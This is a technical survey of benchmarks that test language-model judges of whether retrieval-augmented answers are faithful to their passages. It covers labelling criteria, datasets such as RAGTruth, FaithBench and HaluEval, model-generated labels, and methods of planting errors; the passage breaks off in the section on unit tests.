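# Benchmarks for language-model judges of whether answers are faithful to retrieved passages

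## What does a faithfulness judge have to decide, and what does it mean to test one?

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search step fetches passages from a collection of documents, such as a company's manuals or a medical archive, so that a language model does not have to answer a question from memory alone. The model, called the generator, receives the question and the passages (its context) and writes an answer that should be based on them. Generators sometimes misreport the context or add things they learned in training, and in a busy system people do not have time to check every answer against its sources. Developers therefore use a second language model, the judge, which reads the question, the context and the answer and decides whether the answer is faithful, meaning that the context supports every factual claim in it.

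Judges also make mistakes, and a judge benchmark measures how many. It is a set of questions, contexts and answers, with each answer given a reference label, the verdict the benchmark treats as correct. The judge grades the answers without seeing the labels, and its score depends on how closely its verdicts match them. Much of the difficulty in testing a judge is deciding which verdicts are correct.

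Suppose someone asks when the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened, and the search step returns this (invented) passage: "The Sydney Harbour Bridge opened in March 1932, after about eight years of construction. Its arch spans 503 metres." The generator might reply "It opened in March 1932", which the passage supports, or "It opened in March 1930", which the passage contradicts. It might also reply "It opened in March 1932 and carries trains as well as cars". The bridge does carry trains, but the passage doesn't mention them, so that half of the answer is true but unsupported. Or the generator might decline to answer, saying "I don't have that information."

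The answers with the right date and the wrong date are easy to grade. The refusal and the answer about trains are harder, and people who build these tests disagree on how to grade them.

### Faithful and factually correct

Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, wrote the two competing criteria as functions that return 1 for a hallucination (the field's word for content a model has made up) and 0 otherwise:

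y_faith(a, R) = 1 if the answer a contains at least one claim c such that R ⊭ c

y_fact(a, R) = 1 if the answer a contains at least one claim c such that R ⊨ ¬c, or such that c is a specific factual claim and is false

R is the reference text and c is the claim. R ⊨ c means that R gives sufficient evidence for c, R ⊭ c means that it does not, and R ⊨ ¬c means that R contradicts c. Valjakka and colleagues intended R to be a short list of reference answers. If R is the retrieved context instead, y_faith matches the definition of faithfulness given above, except that the labels are reversed and 1 marks a failure.

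| Answer | Relation to the passage | y_faith | y_fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| It opened in March 1932. | supported | 0 | 0 |
| It opened in March 1930. | contradicted | 1 | 1 |
| It opened in March 1932 and carries trains as well as cars. | one claim supported, one unsupported but true | 1 | 0 |
| I don't have that information. | no claim about the bridge | 0 | 0 |

The functions give different verdicts only in the trains example. Such cases are common enough to matter. Valjakka and colleagues found that, for most of the judges they tested, changing the criterion in the prompt moved the verdicts noticeably closer to human labels of factual correctness.

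Because of its first condition, y_fact also returns 1 for a true claim that R contradicts. That is reasonable when R is a checked answer key, but less so when R is whatever a search engine returned. If the passage had misprinted 1932 as 1923, y_fact would flag the answer "1932" even though it is true. A simpler definition works better for RAG, where an answer is factually correct if its claims are true in the world, whatever the context says. Under that definition, "1932" would be correct although unfaithful to the misprinted passage, and "1923" would be faithful but false.

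A faithful answer can be false, but one reason to grade faithfulness is that it is better defined than truth. *TRUE* (Honovich, Aharoni and colleagues, 2022) ignores truth in the world because settling it depends on the knowledge, values and beliefs of whoever is asked, whereas judging faithfulness requires only the two texts. Another reason is that unsupported details are unreliable in practice. *RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024), a large set of RAG answers with human labels, counts such details as hallucinations even where they might be true, because models often get them wrong and models' stored knowledge goes out of date. It also tags the details that might be true as "implicit_true", so that people with less strict applications can accept them.

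### Full support and the absence of contradiction

A judge can also apply a weaker test than either function and check only whether the answer contradicts the context. This test gives the same verdicts as y_fact on the four answers about the bridge, but it would also pass the answer "It opened in March 1932, and Gustave Eiffel designed it". The claim about Eiffel is false, but it doesn't contradict the passage, which does not mention him.

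Bal and Puhan (2026), in *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, compared five ways of fetching passages for 250 biomedical questions, using GPT-4o-mini as both generator and judge. They also ran a control in which the generator received no passages. The mean faithfulness score was between 0.893 and 0.902 with retrieval and 0.978 without it, and the control's 95% interval (0.965 to 0.990) lay wholly above the others. If faithfulness requires full support from the passages, an answer that asserts anything specific without them should score close to zero. The score for whether the answers addressed the question fell from between 0.658 and 0.701 with retrieval to 0.287 without it.

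Bal and Puhan call the 0.978 a measurement artefact and trace it to the metric, which comes from DeepEval, an open-source evaluation library. DeepEval's documentation page, *Faithfulness*, counts a claim as truthful if it "does not contradict any facts" in the retrieved context, and an option to penalise ambiguous claims is off by default. Yet the FAQ on the same page gives a stricter rule, under which a claim that is true in the real world but missing from the retrieved text is unfaithful. Bal and Puhan's methods section likewise defines the metric as support for every claim. Even people who work with the two criteria evidently confuse them. The faithfulness check in *AuditKIT* (2026), another evaluation toolkit, fails unsupported claims as well as contradicted ones. Faithfulness scores from different tools may therefore not measure the same thing.

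The choice matters because a judge that looks only for contradictions misses the more common kind of error. Niu and colleagues sorted the errors in their collection into conflicts with the context and "baseless" additions, and found the additions significantly more common, especially in question answering.

Judging full support also takes some interpretation. The labelling scheme in *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (2025), made for sentences in summaries, accepts wording weaker than the source but treats stronger wording as fabrication. It would accept "The bridge opened in the 1930s" but not "It opened on the first of March 1932". A separate label covers sentences that follow from the source only with outside knowledge, such as "The bridge opened before the Second World War", since the passage gives no date for the war. A strict judge would have to reject that sentence, which seems pedantic,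 while a lenient one has to decide how much outside knowledge is too much. Another label covers sentences open to more than one reading.

### What the judge marks, and what kind of judge it is

An answer usually contains several claims, and a verdict can apply to the whole answer, each sentence, each claim, or, at the finest level, a marked span of words. In one example from Niu and colleagues, a passage about ultrasound scans recommends weeks 20 to 32 for a 3D scan and adds that the best pictures come between weeks 24 and 30. The generated answer said the best pictures come between weeks 20 and 32, and the annotators marked only those words as a conflict.

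The unit of judgment affects both the score and what human labels mean. If nine of an answer's ten claims are supported, a rule that fails the whole answer for one unsupported claim gives 0, while a rule that scores the share of supported claims gives 0.9. Similarly, a person grading a whole text may pass it despite a bad sentence. *Averaging Bias* (2026) studies this problem in summaries by comparing labels on whole summaries with models' verdicts on their sentences. To check those verdicts, an annotator labelled 492 sentences from 100 summaries. The most accurate model, Qwen3-32B, disagreed with the annotator on 10 to 14% of them, depending on the dataset.

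Several kinds of system can judge faithfulness. The oldest still in wide use is the entailment model, which takes a source text and a statement and estimates the probability that the statement follows from the source. It applies y_faith more or less by design, and cannot tell whether an unsupported statement is true or false. A detector is a smaller model trained specifically to flag unsupported text. For example, FactCC was trained on summaries corrupted by simple rules, and Gekhman, Herzig and colleagues (2023), in *TrueTeacher*, trained consistency checkers on synthetic examples they generated. Niu and colleagues trained a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on their span labels and got results competitive with prompting GPT-4.

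"Judge" ordinarily means a prompted language model, which is a general model given written instructions. Those instructions can change its verdicts substantially. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven prompt templates on about 400 human-labelled responses. When asked for a single verdict on the whole response, GPT-4o passed 94% of the responses that people had marked as not grounded in the source. When asked to label every sentence as supported, unsupported, contradictory or in need of no source, it passed 32% of them, but wrongly rejected responses rose from 1% to 17%. Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet shifted in the same direction.

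*Ragas* (Es, James and colleagues, 2023) divides the answer into still smaller units, using two prompts. The model first receives the question and the answer, and turns each sentence of the answer into one or more short statements. It then receives the context and the statements, and gives a brief explanation and a yes or no on whether the context supports each one. The score is F = |V| / |S|, where |S| is the number of statements and |V| is the number the model judged supported. The answer about the trains splits into two statements, one of them supported, and scores 0.5.

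The refusal is awkward for this method. By the definition, it contains no factual claim and so cannot be unfaithful. But the first prompt asks for at least one statement from every sentence, and the passage cannot support "the speaker does not have that information". In *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, Mohammadi (2026) ran RAGAS on 20 answers to questions that the supplied material covered only in part, where admitting a gap was often correct. Every answer scored below 1, including the five he had judged clean by hand. RAGAS had counted "I don't have that information" as unsupported, along with advice and simple arithmetic on figures in the material. The test was very small, with 20 answers and one labeller, but the result is what the design of the prompts would lead one to expect. A no-contradiction metric would presumably give the same refusal full marks.

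Es and colleagues also ran what was, in effect, a small judge benchmark. They took 50 Wikipedia pages and had ChatGPT answer a question about each one twice, once with the page's introduction and once without. Two people then chose the more faithful answer in each pair. RAGAS agreed with them in 95% of cases. ChatGPT agreed in 72% when asked to score each answer from 0 to 10, and in 54% when asked directly which was better, where guessing would give about 50%. So the procedure built around a model can greatly affect how well it judges. However, the test was easy for RAGAS, because one answer in each pair was written without the introduction.

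### Tests of generators and tests of judges

Many benchmarks with "faithfulness" or "grounding" in their descriptions test the generator. Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues (2025), in *FaithEval*, wrote 4,900 problems in which the context lacks the answer, supports two conflicting answers, or argues for something false. One context explains at length that wood is magnetic, and the generator must then say why a branch floats on water. The faithful answer is the magnetic one. GPT-4o got 96.3% of these science questions right with no context, but gave the answer that the context supported only 47.5% of the time. Ming and colleagues could score this without a judge, because the answers are short and a program can look for the expected words. (They did use one earlier on, to help check that their altered contexts supported the intended answer and no other.)

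Word matching stops working once answers run to paragraphs, so testing a generator on long answers depends on a judge. FACTS Grounding, by Jacovi and colleagues, has 1,719 prompts, each with a document of up to 32,000 tokens (word pieces) and a request that calls for a long reply. Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each grade every reply. A reply passes a judge if that judge finds no ungrounded claim in it, and a generator's score is its average pass rate across the three judges. Because a vague reply can be grounded but useless, the judges also check whether each reply meets the request, and a reply fails if all three decide it doesn't. This check lowered scores by 1 to 5% and moved Gemini 1.5 Flash from first place to second.

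The scores depend heavily on which model is the judge. On the public half of the prompts, before that second check, the same replies from OpenAI's o1-mini passed 70.8% of the time with Gemini 1.5 Pro as judge and 50.2% with GPT-4o. The top five generators in the final ranking are within five points of one another. Averaging over three judges reduces the effect of differences between them but cannot remove an error they share, and all three made the same kind of error on the human-labelled responses. Even with the template chosen for each, Gemini passed 56% of the ungrounded responses, Claude 45% and GPT-4o 32%.

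The second version of the benchmark, in *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), keeps the prompts and replaces the judges with Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5. On 320 fresh human-rated responses, both scored about 65 out of 100 on macro-F1, which gives grounded and ungrounded responses equal weight. The first judges scored about 70 on the earlier set, but the new ones are not necessarily worse, because Gemini 1.5 Pro scored only 57 on the new set with the old prompt. A leaderboard of generators is limited by the quality of its judges, which has to be tested against labels the judges did not produce.

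Labelled datasets for testing faithfulness judges existed before RAG became popular. Around 2020, researchers working on news summarisation began asking annotators whether each automatic summary agreed with its article. In one collection, by Maynez and others, only about a tenth of the summaries did. Each group had its own labelling scheme, and many judged a metric by whether it ranked whole summarisation systems correctly, which shows little about how accurate it is on any single text. In *TRUE* (2022), Honovich and colleagues combined eleven such datasets, five from summarisation and the rest from dialogue, fact verification and paraphrase. They reduced all the labels to consistent or inconsistent and scored twelve metrics on individual examples. Later datasets were made for RAG. *RAGTruth* has nearly 18,000 answers with marked spans, and RAGBench has about 100,000 examples from twelve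 component datasets, by the count in *Evidence-Aligned Entity Verification for Hallucination Detection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026). ContextualJudgeBench, which shows a judge two answers to the same question and asks for the better one, was designed from the outset to test judges.

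## Where do the passages and the naturally occurring answers come from?

People who build judge benchmarks usually take questions and documents from other researchers' question-answering or summarisation datasets, have several language models write answers, and then search the answers for natural errors, meaning unfaithful statements the models made without being told to. The choice of dataset determines how long the passages are, how much irrelevant text they contain, whether they hold enough evidence for an answer, and how much of that evidence the judge already learned in training.

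### Borrowed and purpose-built questions

Many older question-answering datasets test reading comprehension, with passages from Wikipedia and expected answers of a few words copied from the passage. *RAG-QA Arena* (2024) criticises both the reliance on Wikipedia and the short answers, which are unlike the long ones modern generators write. Short answers also give a judge very little to check. *RAGChecker* (2024), a toolkit for diagnosing RAG systems, reuses such datasets but drops the easiest questions and has GPT-4 expand the short reference answers.

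Search logs are closer to real use. MS MARCO, which supplies questions to several judge benchmarks, pairs queries that people typed into a web search engine with short extracts from web pages. Specialised documents are closer still to what many RAG systems handle. *RAGBench* (Friel, Belyi and Sanyal, 2024) combines datasets whose documents include a Jeep manual, IBM support notes, financial reports and legal contracts. Its contexts range from about 100 tokens to 11,000 for a contract.

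Longer contexts probably make a judge's task harder. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, built the TRIVIA+ benchmark from five question-answering datasets, with contexts of up to 94,000 characters. They scored judges by F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged answers that are unfaithful) with recall (the share of unfaithful answers the judge catches). Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.72 on contexts of 1,000 to 5,000 characters and 0.62 on longer ones. A fine-tuned Mistral 7B dropped from 0.70 to 0.50. Length may not explain the whole drop, because the long contexts may also come from different datasets and have a different share of unfaithful answers, which would change F1 even if length had no effect.

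*GaRAGe* (Sorodoc, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) introduces a new set of questions and passages, built to make the retrieval realistic. A language model planned web searches, read the results and wrote questions that draw on several of them. A search step then fetched passages for each question from the web and, for some questions, from four specialised collections: Enron emails, abstracts of scientific papers, Amazon troubleshooting guides and US company filings. Professional annotators discarded invalid questions, labelled every passage and wrote a long answer from the relevant ones. The set has 2,366 questions and over 35,000 passages, or about 15 per question. Of the passages, 31% answer the question, 26% give related information, 8% are outdated, 27% are irrelevant, and the rest are labelled "unknown".

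These labels show a weakness in the definition of faithfulness. An answer based on an outdated passage counts as faithful, even though users wouldn't want it. When Sorodoc and colleagues had GPT-4o grade the same answers against only the relevant passages instead of all of them, the share of Gemini 1.5's answers that passed fell from 81% to 68%. This problem would not appear in a benchmark that supplies only relevant passages.

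For 427 of the GaRAGe questions, the passages do not contain enough evidence for an answer. Older datasets can have the same gap, less deliberately, when retrieved passages are added to them. *Measuring and Enhancing Trustworthiness of LLMs in RAG through Grounded Attributions* (2024) counts 793 unanswerable questions out of 1,000 in ELI5, a set of questions from a Reddit forum. Such questions are useful in a judge benchmark because generators handle them badly. The best model Sorodoc and colleagues tried declined to answer only 31% of the time when it should have. The answers therefore include many natural errors, as well as refusals, which are awkward for judges to grade. Some researchers leave these questions out. *LUMINA* (2025), a paper about a hallucination detector, uses only the answerable part of the HalluRAG dataset, which probably makes the test easier.

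### What the judge already knows

A judge should check an answer against the passage, but it may also have learned the facts in training. In the Sydney Harbour Bridge example, a judge could reject "It opened in March 1930" without using the passage, because the real date appears many times in its training data. It may also accept the answer about trains because its training data supports the claim, even though the passage doesn't. On well-known subjects, prior knowledge therefore helps a judge catch contradictions but makes it more likely to miss unsupported claims that happen to be true. The net effect on its score depends on the mix of errors in the benchmark. A judge would have no prior knowledge of a company's internal documents, so its accuracy on them could be quite different.

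Language models seem more likely to answer from memory instead of the passage when the fact is familiar. GPT-4o often failed to follow FaithEval's altered contexts about school science. In contrast, *Eval-Pair Matrix* (Selvam and Ghosh, 2026) altered facts in GaRAGe's passages, which often concern recent or obscure matters, and only 22 of 897 generated answers gave the original fact alone. Both results are about generators, and judges may behave differently.

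Datasets based on Wikipedia are the most exposed to this problem. GaRAGe looks better, since 55% of its questions concern little-known subjects and annotators marked how well known each subject is, so one could compare a judge's accuracy on famous and obscure topics. However, the four collections that Sorodoc and colleagues describe as private all consist of public documents, which a judge may have seen in training. A more direct check is to give the judge the question and answer without the context. If it still does better than chance, it must be relying on memory or on the style of the answers. Niu and colleagues did not run this control on RAGTruth, the most widely used set of natural errors.

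### RAGTruth

Niu and colleagues began with 2,965 inputs for three tasks. For question answering, they sampled 989 MS MARCO questions about daily life and kept three passages for each. For what they call data-to-text writing, they took Yelp records of 1,033 restaurants and nightlife venues, added up to three customer reviews for each, and asked for an objective overview. For summarisation, they used 943 news articles, a third of them recent. They chose everyday questions and only a few fields from each Yelp record to make the annotators' work easier. The contexts are short, averaging 381 words.

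Six models then responded to every input, producing 17,790 answers. The prompts were plain and were not designed to provoke mistakes. Annotators with degrees in English, communications or similar subjects saw each input beside its six answers and marked every span that the input contradicted or did not support. Two people labelled each answer independently, and a third reviewed it if their labels differed considerably.

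The annotators also graded both conflicts and baseless additions as evident or subtle, which makes four types. A wrong number or a misspelled name is an evident conflict, while a word that changes the severity of what the source says is a subtle one. An invented detail is an evident baseless addition, and an inference or sentiment that goes beyond the source is a subtle one. The annotators followed a separate rule for the Yelp records, which often have empty fields. For example, if the field for outdoor seating was empty and the generator wrote that the restaurant had no outdoor seating, they marked an error but gave it a separate tag so that others could ignore it.

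At least one error appears in 43% of the answers. The rate is 69% for the Yelp overviews and about 30% for the other two tasks, and it varies even more between generators:

| Generator | Answers with an error (of 2,965) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 401 | 14% |
| GPT-4 | 406 | 14% |
| Llama 2 70B | 1,395 | 47% |
| Llama 2 13B | 1,677 | 57% |
| Llama 2 7B | 1,832 | 62% |
| Mistral 7B | 1,953 | 66% |

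The four Llama 2 and Mistral models wrote 89% of the faulty answers, and 58% of the answers they wrote are faulty. A rule that flagged all their answers without reading them would therefore score an F1 of 0.70 across the whole collection. A prompted judge has no obvious way to exploit this, but a detector trained on the collection could learn to recognise how Llama 2 and Mistral write.

When Niu and colleagues published the collection in January 2024, the best prompted judge was GPT-4 Turbo, with an F1 of 0.63 over the three tasks. Their fine-tuned Llama 2 13B reached 0.79. GPT-4 Turbo's main fault was false alarms. In question answering, it caught 91% of the faulty answers, but only a third of the answers it flagged were faulty.

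Later judges have done better. GPT-4 Turbo had scored below 0.5 on the question-answering part. Chen and colleagues got 0.62 from Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a carefully written prompt, close to the 0.67 of a Mistral 7B fine-tuned on the data. On the summaries, Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025) found in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* that GPT-4o reached a balanced accuracy of 85%. Balanced accuracy is the average of a judge's accuracy on faithful and on unfaithful items, so guessing gives 50%. These are models from 2024, and the strongest judges of late 2026 would presumably score higher.

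### FaithBench and the choice of hard cases

Niu and colleagues labelled every answer they collected, including thousands that any detector could have graded. In *FaithBench*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2024) tried to have annotators label only difficult ones. They started from a leaderboard run by Vectara, a company that sells RAG software, which already held summaries of the same passages by dozens of models. Some of those passages are easy to misread. For example, one puts a sentence about "Hourglass", a song by the duo Disclosure, next to a sentence about James Taylor's album of the same name, and GPT-4o wrote that the song was on the album.

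Bao and colleagues ran five detectors on summaries written by ten models from eight families: TrueTeacher, an entailment model from TRUE, Vectara's own HHEM-2.1-Open, and GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo as prompted judges. They counted a summary as challenging if the detectors disagreed about it, and kept the passages for which at least seven of the ten summaries were challenging. After discarding noisy passages, such as those with stray captions or advertisements, they had 660 summaries of 66 passages. A later version has 750 summaries of 75 passages.

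Eleven annotators, most of them specialists in hallucination detection, marked spans in the summaries with graded labels. "Unwanted" covers contradictions and false or unverifiable additions, as when a passage says penguins cannot fly and the summary says no birds can. "Benign" covers additions that the passage does not support but a reader would accept, such as President Biden's first name. "Questionable" covers cases where people might reasonably disagree, such as shortening "2 hours 45 minutes" to "almost 3 hours". Each summary gets the worst label among its spans, or "consistent" if it has no marked spans.

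To score detectors, Bao and colleagues combined the unwanted and questionable labels into one class and the benign and consistent labels into another. This tests faithfulness only approximately, because a judge that strictly required support from the passage would be marked wrong for flagging benign summaries. The best of the twelve detectors they tested, GPT-4 Turbo, had a balanced accuracy of 58%. GPT-3.5 Turbo had 45%, which is worse than guessing.

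FaithBench selects items this way on the grounds that people learn little from labelling errors that software already finds. This is reasonable, since an item that every detector gets right cannot help to rank them. But selecting by disagreement can miss difficult items. If all five detectors make the same mistake, they agree, and the method treats the summary as easy. FaithBench may therefore contain few of the errors developers would most like to know about, those that no detector catches.

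The method also limits the average accuracy of the five detectors. If three of them pass a summary and two flag it, either three or two are right, so their average accuracy on that summary is 60% or 40%. For a split of four to one, it is 80% or 20%. Up to three of the ten summaries for each passage are not subject to this limit, but the scores near 50% still result partly from the selection, and do not mean that these detectors are nearly useless on ordinary text.

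The five detectors' balanced accuracy averaged 51.5%, against 53.7% for the seven others. This is only weak evidence that the selection counted against those five in particular, because the difference is small and the two sets of models are rather different. Tamber and colleagues' results are more informative. They ran six models with the prompt that GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo had used during the selection, and again with a prompt from FACTS Grounding that had not been used in the selection. They tested both prompts on FaithBench, on RAGTruth's summaries, and on two other sets of labelled summaries, AggreFact and TofuEval. The table gives the balanced accuracy with the selection prompt minus that with the FACTS prompt, in percentage points.

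| Judge | AggreFact | RAGTruth summaries | TofuEval | FaithBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −1.2 | +2.5 | +5.3 | −3.4 |
| o3-mini | +0.5 | +3.4 | +6.4 | −5.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.1 | −0.3 | +3.5 | −7.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +5.3 | +0.8 | +1.8 | −9.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | +6.8 | +7.3 | +14.6 | +3.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | +5.9 | +6.1 | +6.2 | +0.8 |

For all six models, FaithBench is the dataset on which the selection prompt does worst relative to the other prompt. Only one of the six, GPT-4o, was used in the selection, so the disadvantage seems to extend to any judge that follows the same instructions. We would expect this pattern if the selection had gathered the cases that this prompt handles badly, but it isn't proof, because FaithBench also differs from the other datasets in other ways. Anyone who used FaithBench to choose between the two prompts could easily pick the wrong one for ordinary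 text.

GPT-4o made an unwanted error in 39% of its FaithBench summaries, but Bao and colleagues warn that such figures hold only for challenging samples. A judge's precision on these samples is similarly limited, because precision depends on how common errors are.

Of the judges that Tamber and colleagues tested without human-annotated examples, o3-mini was the best. It reached 69% on FaithBench with the benign and questionable summaries removed, compared with about 80% on the RAGTruth summaries using the same prompt. FaithBench is therefore still hard and still separates judges, but it works better as a stress test than as an estimate of accuracy.

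Chen and colleagues enriched TRIVIA+ with errors without using detectors. They had a large commercial model answer questions from the five source datasets and kept the questions where its answer shared very few words with the known correct one. Two smaller models then answered the same questions. In the resulting dataset, 35% of the answers are unfaithful, and the selection doesn't put any detector at a disadvantage. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the method has its own bias, since it may miss subtle errors in answers that otherwise follow the correct wording. They report that detectors did about equally well at different levels of word overlap.

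### Labels from a language model

Human labels are expensive, and Friel and colleagues did without them for most of RAGBench. GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku wrote most of the answers. Their prompt did not tell them to keep to the context, because Friel and colleagues wanted a variety of labels. GPT-4 then decided which sentences of each answer the context supported. This made such a large collection affordable, but it means the reference labels themselves come from a language-model judge.

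Friel and colleagues compared GPT-4's labels with human ones on only one component of RAGBench, the questions about the Jeep manual, and found 93% agreement on whole answers. High agreement is easy to reach because unfaithful answers are rare in RAGBench, at between 1% and 20% depending on the component. If 10% of answers are unfaithful, a labeller that passed everything would agree with people 90% of the time. In the two sets of questions about financial reports, which make up nearly half of the collection, GPT-4 labelled about 1% of answers unfaithful. These questions require arithmetic on tables, and it is hard to tell from GPT-4's labels alone whether the generators made few mistakes or GPT-4 missed them.

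Labels from a language model favour judges that resemble that model. Chen and colleagues scored several detectors on TRIVIA+ against human labels, and again against labels from a commercial language model that agreed with the human ones 75% of the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with a few examples in its prompt, had an F1 of 0.69 against the human labels and 0.93 against the model's, while the fine-tuned Mistral 7B had 0.66 and 0.71. The labelling model was probably also Claude 3.5 Sonnet, since its accuracy matches that judge's to the decimal. If so, the 0.93 mostly measures Claude's agreement with its own labels. Friel and colleagues found that a small model fine-tuned on RAGBench beat prompted judges on many of its components. That model was trained on GPT-4's labels and tested against more of them, so it may simply have been better at predicting those labels.

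### Pooled datasets and ageing answers

Because human labels are so scarce, some researchers combine existing datasets. *SHAM-Bench* (Huang and Lane, 2026) pools six datasets in which people had marked faulty spans, for a total of 6,461 items. Pooling can show whether a detector works on data unlike its training data. The Llama 2 detector that Niu and colleagues had trained on RAGTruth had a sentence-level F1 of 0.87 on RAGTruth's question answering, against 0.61 for a prompted GPT-5-mini. On FaithBench, the detector scored only 0.35, against 0.49 for GPT-5-mini. GPT-5-mini also had the higher average across SHAM-Bench's six tasks (0.69 against 0.64).

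The average is hard to interpret, though, because the datasets do not all test the same thing. In three of them, the generator received no passage, and people checked its answers for factual errors. Huang and Lane later had GPT-5 retrieve a context for each answer, so the detector compares the answer with a text that the annotators did not use. The labels record whether claims are factually correct, not whether that text supports them. These three datasets contain only 9% of the items but make up two of the six tasks, and so a third of the average.

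The datasets also follow different rules for marking spans. In some, annotators marked the shortest wrong phrase, and in others they marked the whole statement around it. *Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026) gives an example in which the same prediction scores from 0.27 to 1.00, depending on the unit annotators marked and the metric paired with it. Huang and Lane believe such differences do not affect the ranking of detectors, but they did not test this.

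About 38% of SHAM-Bench comes from a 2021 dataset of summaries and translations generated by models older than today's language models. Annotators marked 47% of the words in that dataset's summaries as hallucinated, compared with 3% in RAGTruth's. A detector called PsiloQA, which was trained almost entirely on faulty answers and flags nearly everything, has the best sentence-level score on the 2021 dataset's summaries (0.91) and the worst on RAGTruth's (0.09).

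RAGTruth supplies another 41% of the items. Its six generators date from 2023, but researchers still rely on it. *Evidence-Aligned Entity Verification for Hallucination Detection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, from September 2026, tests a new detector on RAGTruth and two components of RAGBench. Old answers can still test how carefully a judge reads, but Tamber and colleagues suggest that newer models make subtler errors. This is plausible but difficult to confirm from the published scores. GPT-5-mini's F1 is far higher on the 2021 summaries (0.89) than on FaithBench (0.49), but Bao and colleagues picked FaithBench's passages for their difficulty, and F1 tends to rise when errors are common.

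One remedy is to have newer models respond to the old inputs and label the results. *LUMINA* uses an extension of RAGTruth's test set with answers from Llama 3 8B, a 2024 model that is now old too. Each refresh also requires more labeling than the last to find the same number of faulty answers, because better generators make fewer mistakes. GPT-4 made mistakes on fewer than 5% of RAGTruth's questions, and at that rate annotators would have to read at least 10,000 answers to find 500 faulty ones.

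## How are unfaithful answers made on purpose, and do they stand in for real errors?

Instead of reading thousands of answers to find unfaithful ones, benchmark builders can plant errors, which means deliberately putting unfaithful statements into answers, usually with the help of a language model. Planting is most attractive where natural errors are rare. For *HalluPeer* (2026), a benchmark about mistakes in scientific peer reviews, two experts checked 1,161 real reviews against the reviewed papers and found only 20 hallucinations. *On A Scale From 1 to 5* (2024) notes that developers of new applications also have few natural failures to test with, and compares planting to the artificial test cases that programmers routinely write.

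Natural errors are also hard to sort by type, whereas someone who plants an error already knows where it is and what kind it is. *OptArgus* (2026) has 6,292 natural outputs, all mathematical optimisation models written by language models. Experts labelled each output only as a whole, because one output can contain several interacting mistakes, and sorting them into exact types would have been expensive and unreliable.

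### Three ways to plant an error

The most direct method is to ask a model for an unfaithful answer. For example, a model might be given the passage about the Sydney Harbour Bridge, the question and the right answer, and told to write something plausible but wrong. It might reply, "The bridge opened in 1934, once engineers had finished testing the arch." This method takes little effort and produces varied mistakes, but it gives little control over which ones appear. In this example, the year contradicts the passage and the testing is an unsupported addition, so the answer doesn't fit a single error type.

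Editing a faithful answer gives more control. For example, an edit might change "eight" to "six" in "It opened in March 1932, after about eight years of construction". The original answer can then serve as a matching faithful item that differs by only one word.

Benchmark builders can also edit the passage. Suppose the generator receives a copy in which the bridge opened in March 1935, and answers "It opened in March 1935". The judge then sees this answer with the original passage, which contradicts it. To get an unsupported addition instead, one could insert a sentence about the opening ceremony into the generator's copy, which the generator may then use. Nobody has told the generator to write something wrong, so the answer should read like any other. The method fails if the generator ignores the edit and answers from memory. Selvam and Ghosh used it for Eval-Pair Matrix, with five checks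 on the items. Parts of ContextualJudgeBench also rely on planted errors.

Some errors fall between natural and planted. When Es and colleagues had ChatGPT answer questions without the relevant text, ChatGPT made the mistakes itself, but withholding the text made them likely. Belikova and Rykov call such errors semi-natural and warn that collections of them contain too many of the mistakes their conditions provoke.

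### HaluEval and HaluBench

*HaluEval* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) used the direct method on a large scale, with 10,000 questions from the Wikipedia-based dataset HotpotQA, 10,000 dialogues and 10,000 news articles. ChatGPT wrote two hallucinated versions of each answer, reply or summary, and then picked the more plausible one. In one example in the prompt, the question is which highway leads to a certain road in Kentucky, and the answer changes from "U.S. Highway 60" to "U.S. Highway 70".

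HaluEval's prompt for question answering describes four kinds of mistake: contradicting the passage, misunderstanding the question, answering at the wrong level of detail, and drawing a conclusion that the passage doesn't allow. An answer can misunderstand the question or give the wrong level of detail and still be faithful to the passage. For example, "It opened in the twentieth century" is too vague to be a good answer, but the passage supports it. A judge would be right to call such an answer faithful, but HaluEval would count that verdict as an error.

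ChatGPT classified 62.6% of the question-answering items correctly from memory in 2023, when guessing would have given 50%. Its accuracy rose to 76.8% when Li and colleagues supplied the relevant facts from Wikipedia, and only this second figure comes close to measuring how well it judges faithfulness. It scored 58.5% on the summaries, which it always saw with the article. ChatGPT had written the unfaithful answers and summaries and then chosen the ones it found most convincing, so its low scores may partly reflect that selection, as with FaithBench.

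*Lynx* (2024) introduces HaluBench and a fine-tuned judge, also called Lynx. To build HaluBench, the researchers took 1,000 items from each of four question-answering datasets, which cover financial reports, medical research, COVID-19 and general reading comprehension, and had GPT-4o edit half of the correct answers. They prompted it to make a subtle change that would leave the answer looking valid until someone inspected the evidence. In one passage about an American football game, a Kansas City player kicks a 42-yard field goal and a Rams player kicks one of 41 yards. The question is which team made the longest kick, and the edited answer is the Rams.

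About 10,000 of HaluBench's 15,000 items come from HaluEval. Another 900 come from RAGTruth, and these are the only ones with natural answers. The headline score, which weights the six datasets equally, was 87.4% for the larger Lynx model and 86.5% for GPT-4o. When expert annotators checked 200 items from the four edited datasets, their agreement was 0.94. If that means about 6% of the labels are doubtful, label error could be larger than the 0.9-point gap between the two judges.

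### GroUSE's unit tests

*GroUSE* (Muller, Loison and colleagues, 2024) applies unit testing, the software practice of checking one small piece of behaviour at a time, to judges of RAG answers. It contains nine sets of 16 tests, mostly using excerpts from Wikipedia. The tests in a set share a question, but the passages and the answer vary slightly, so each test presents a different situation and has its own range of acceptable scores.

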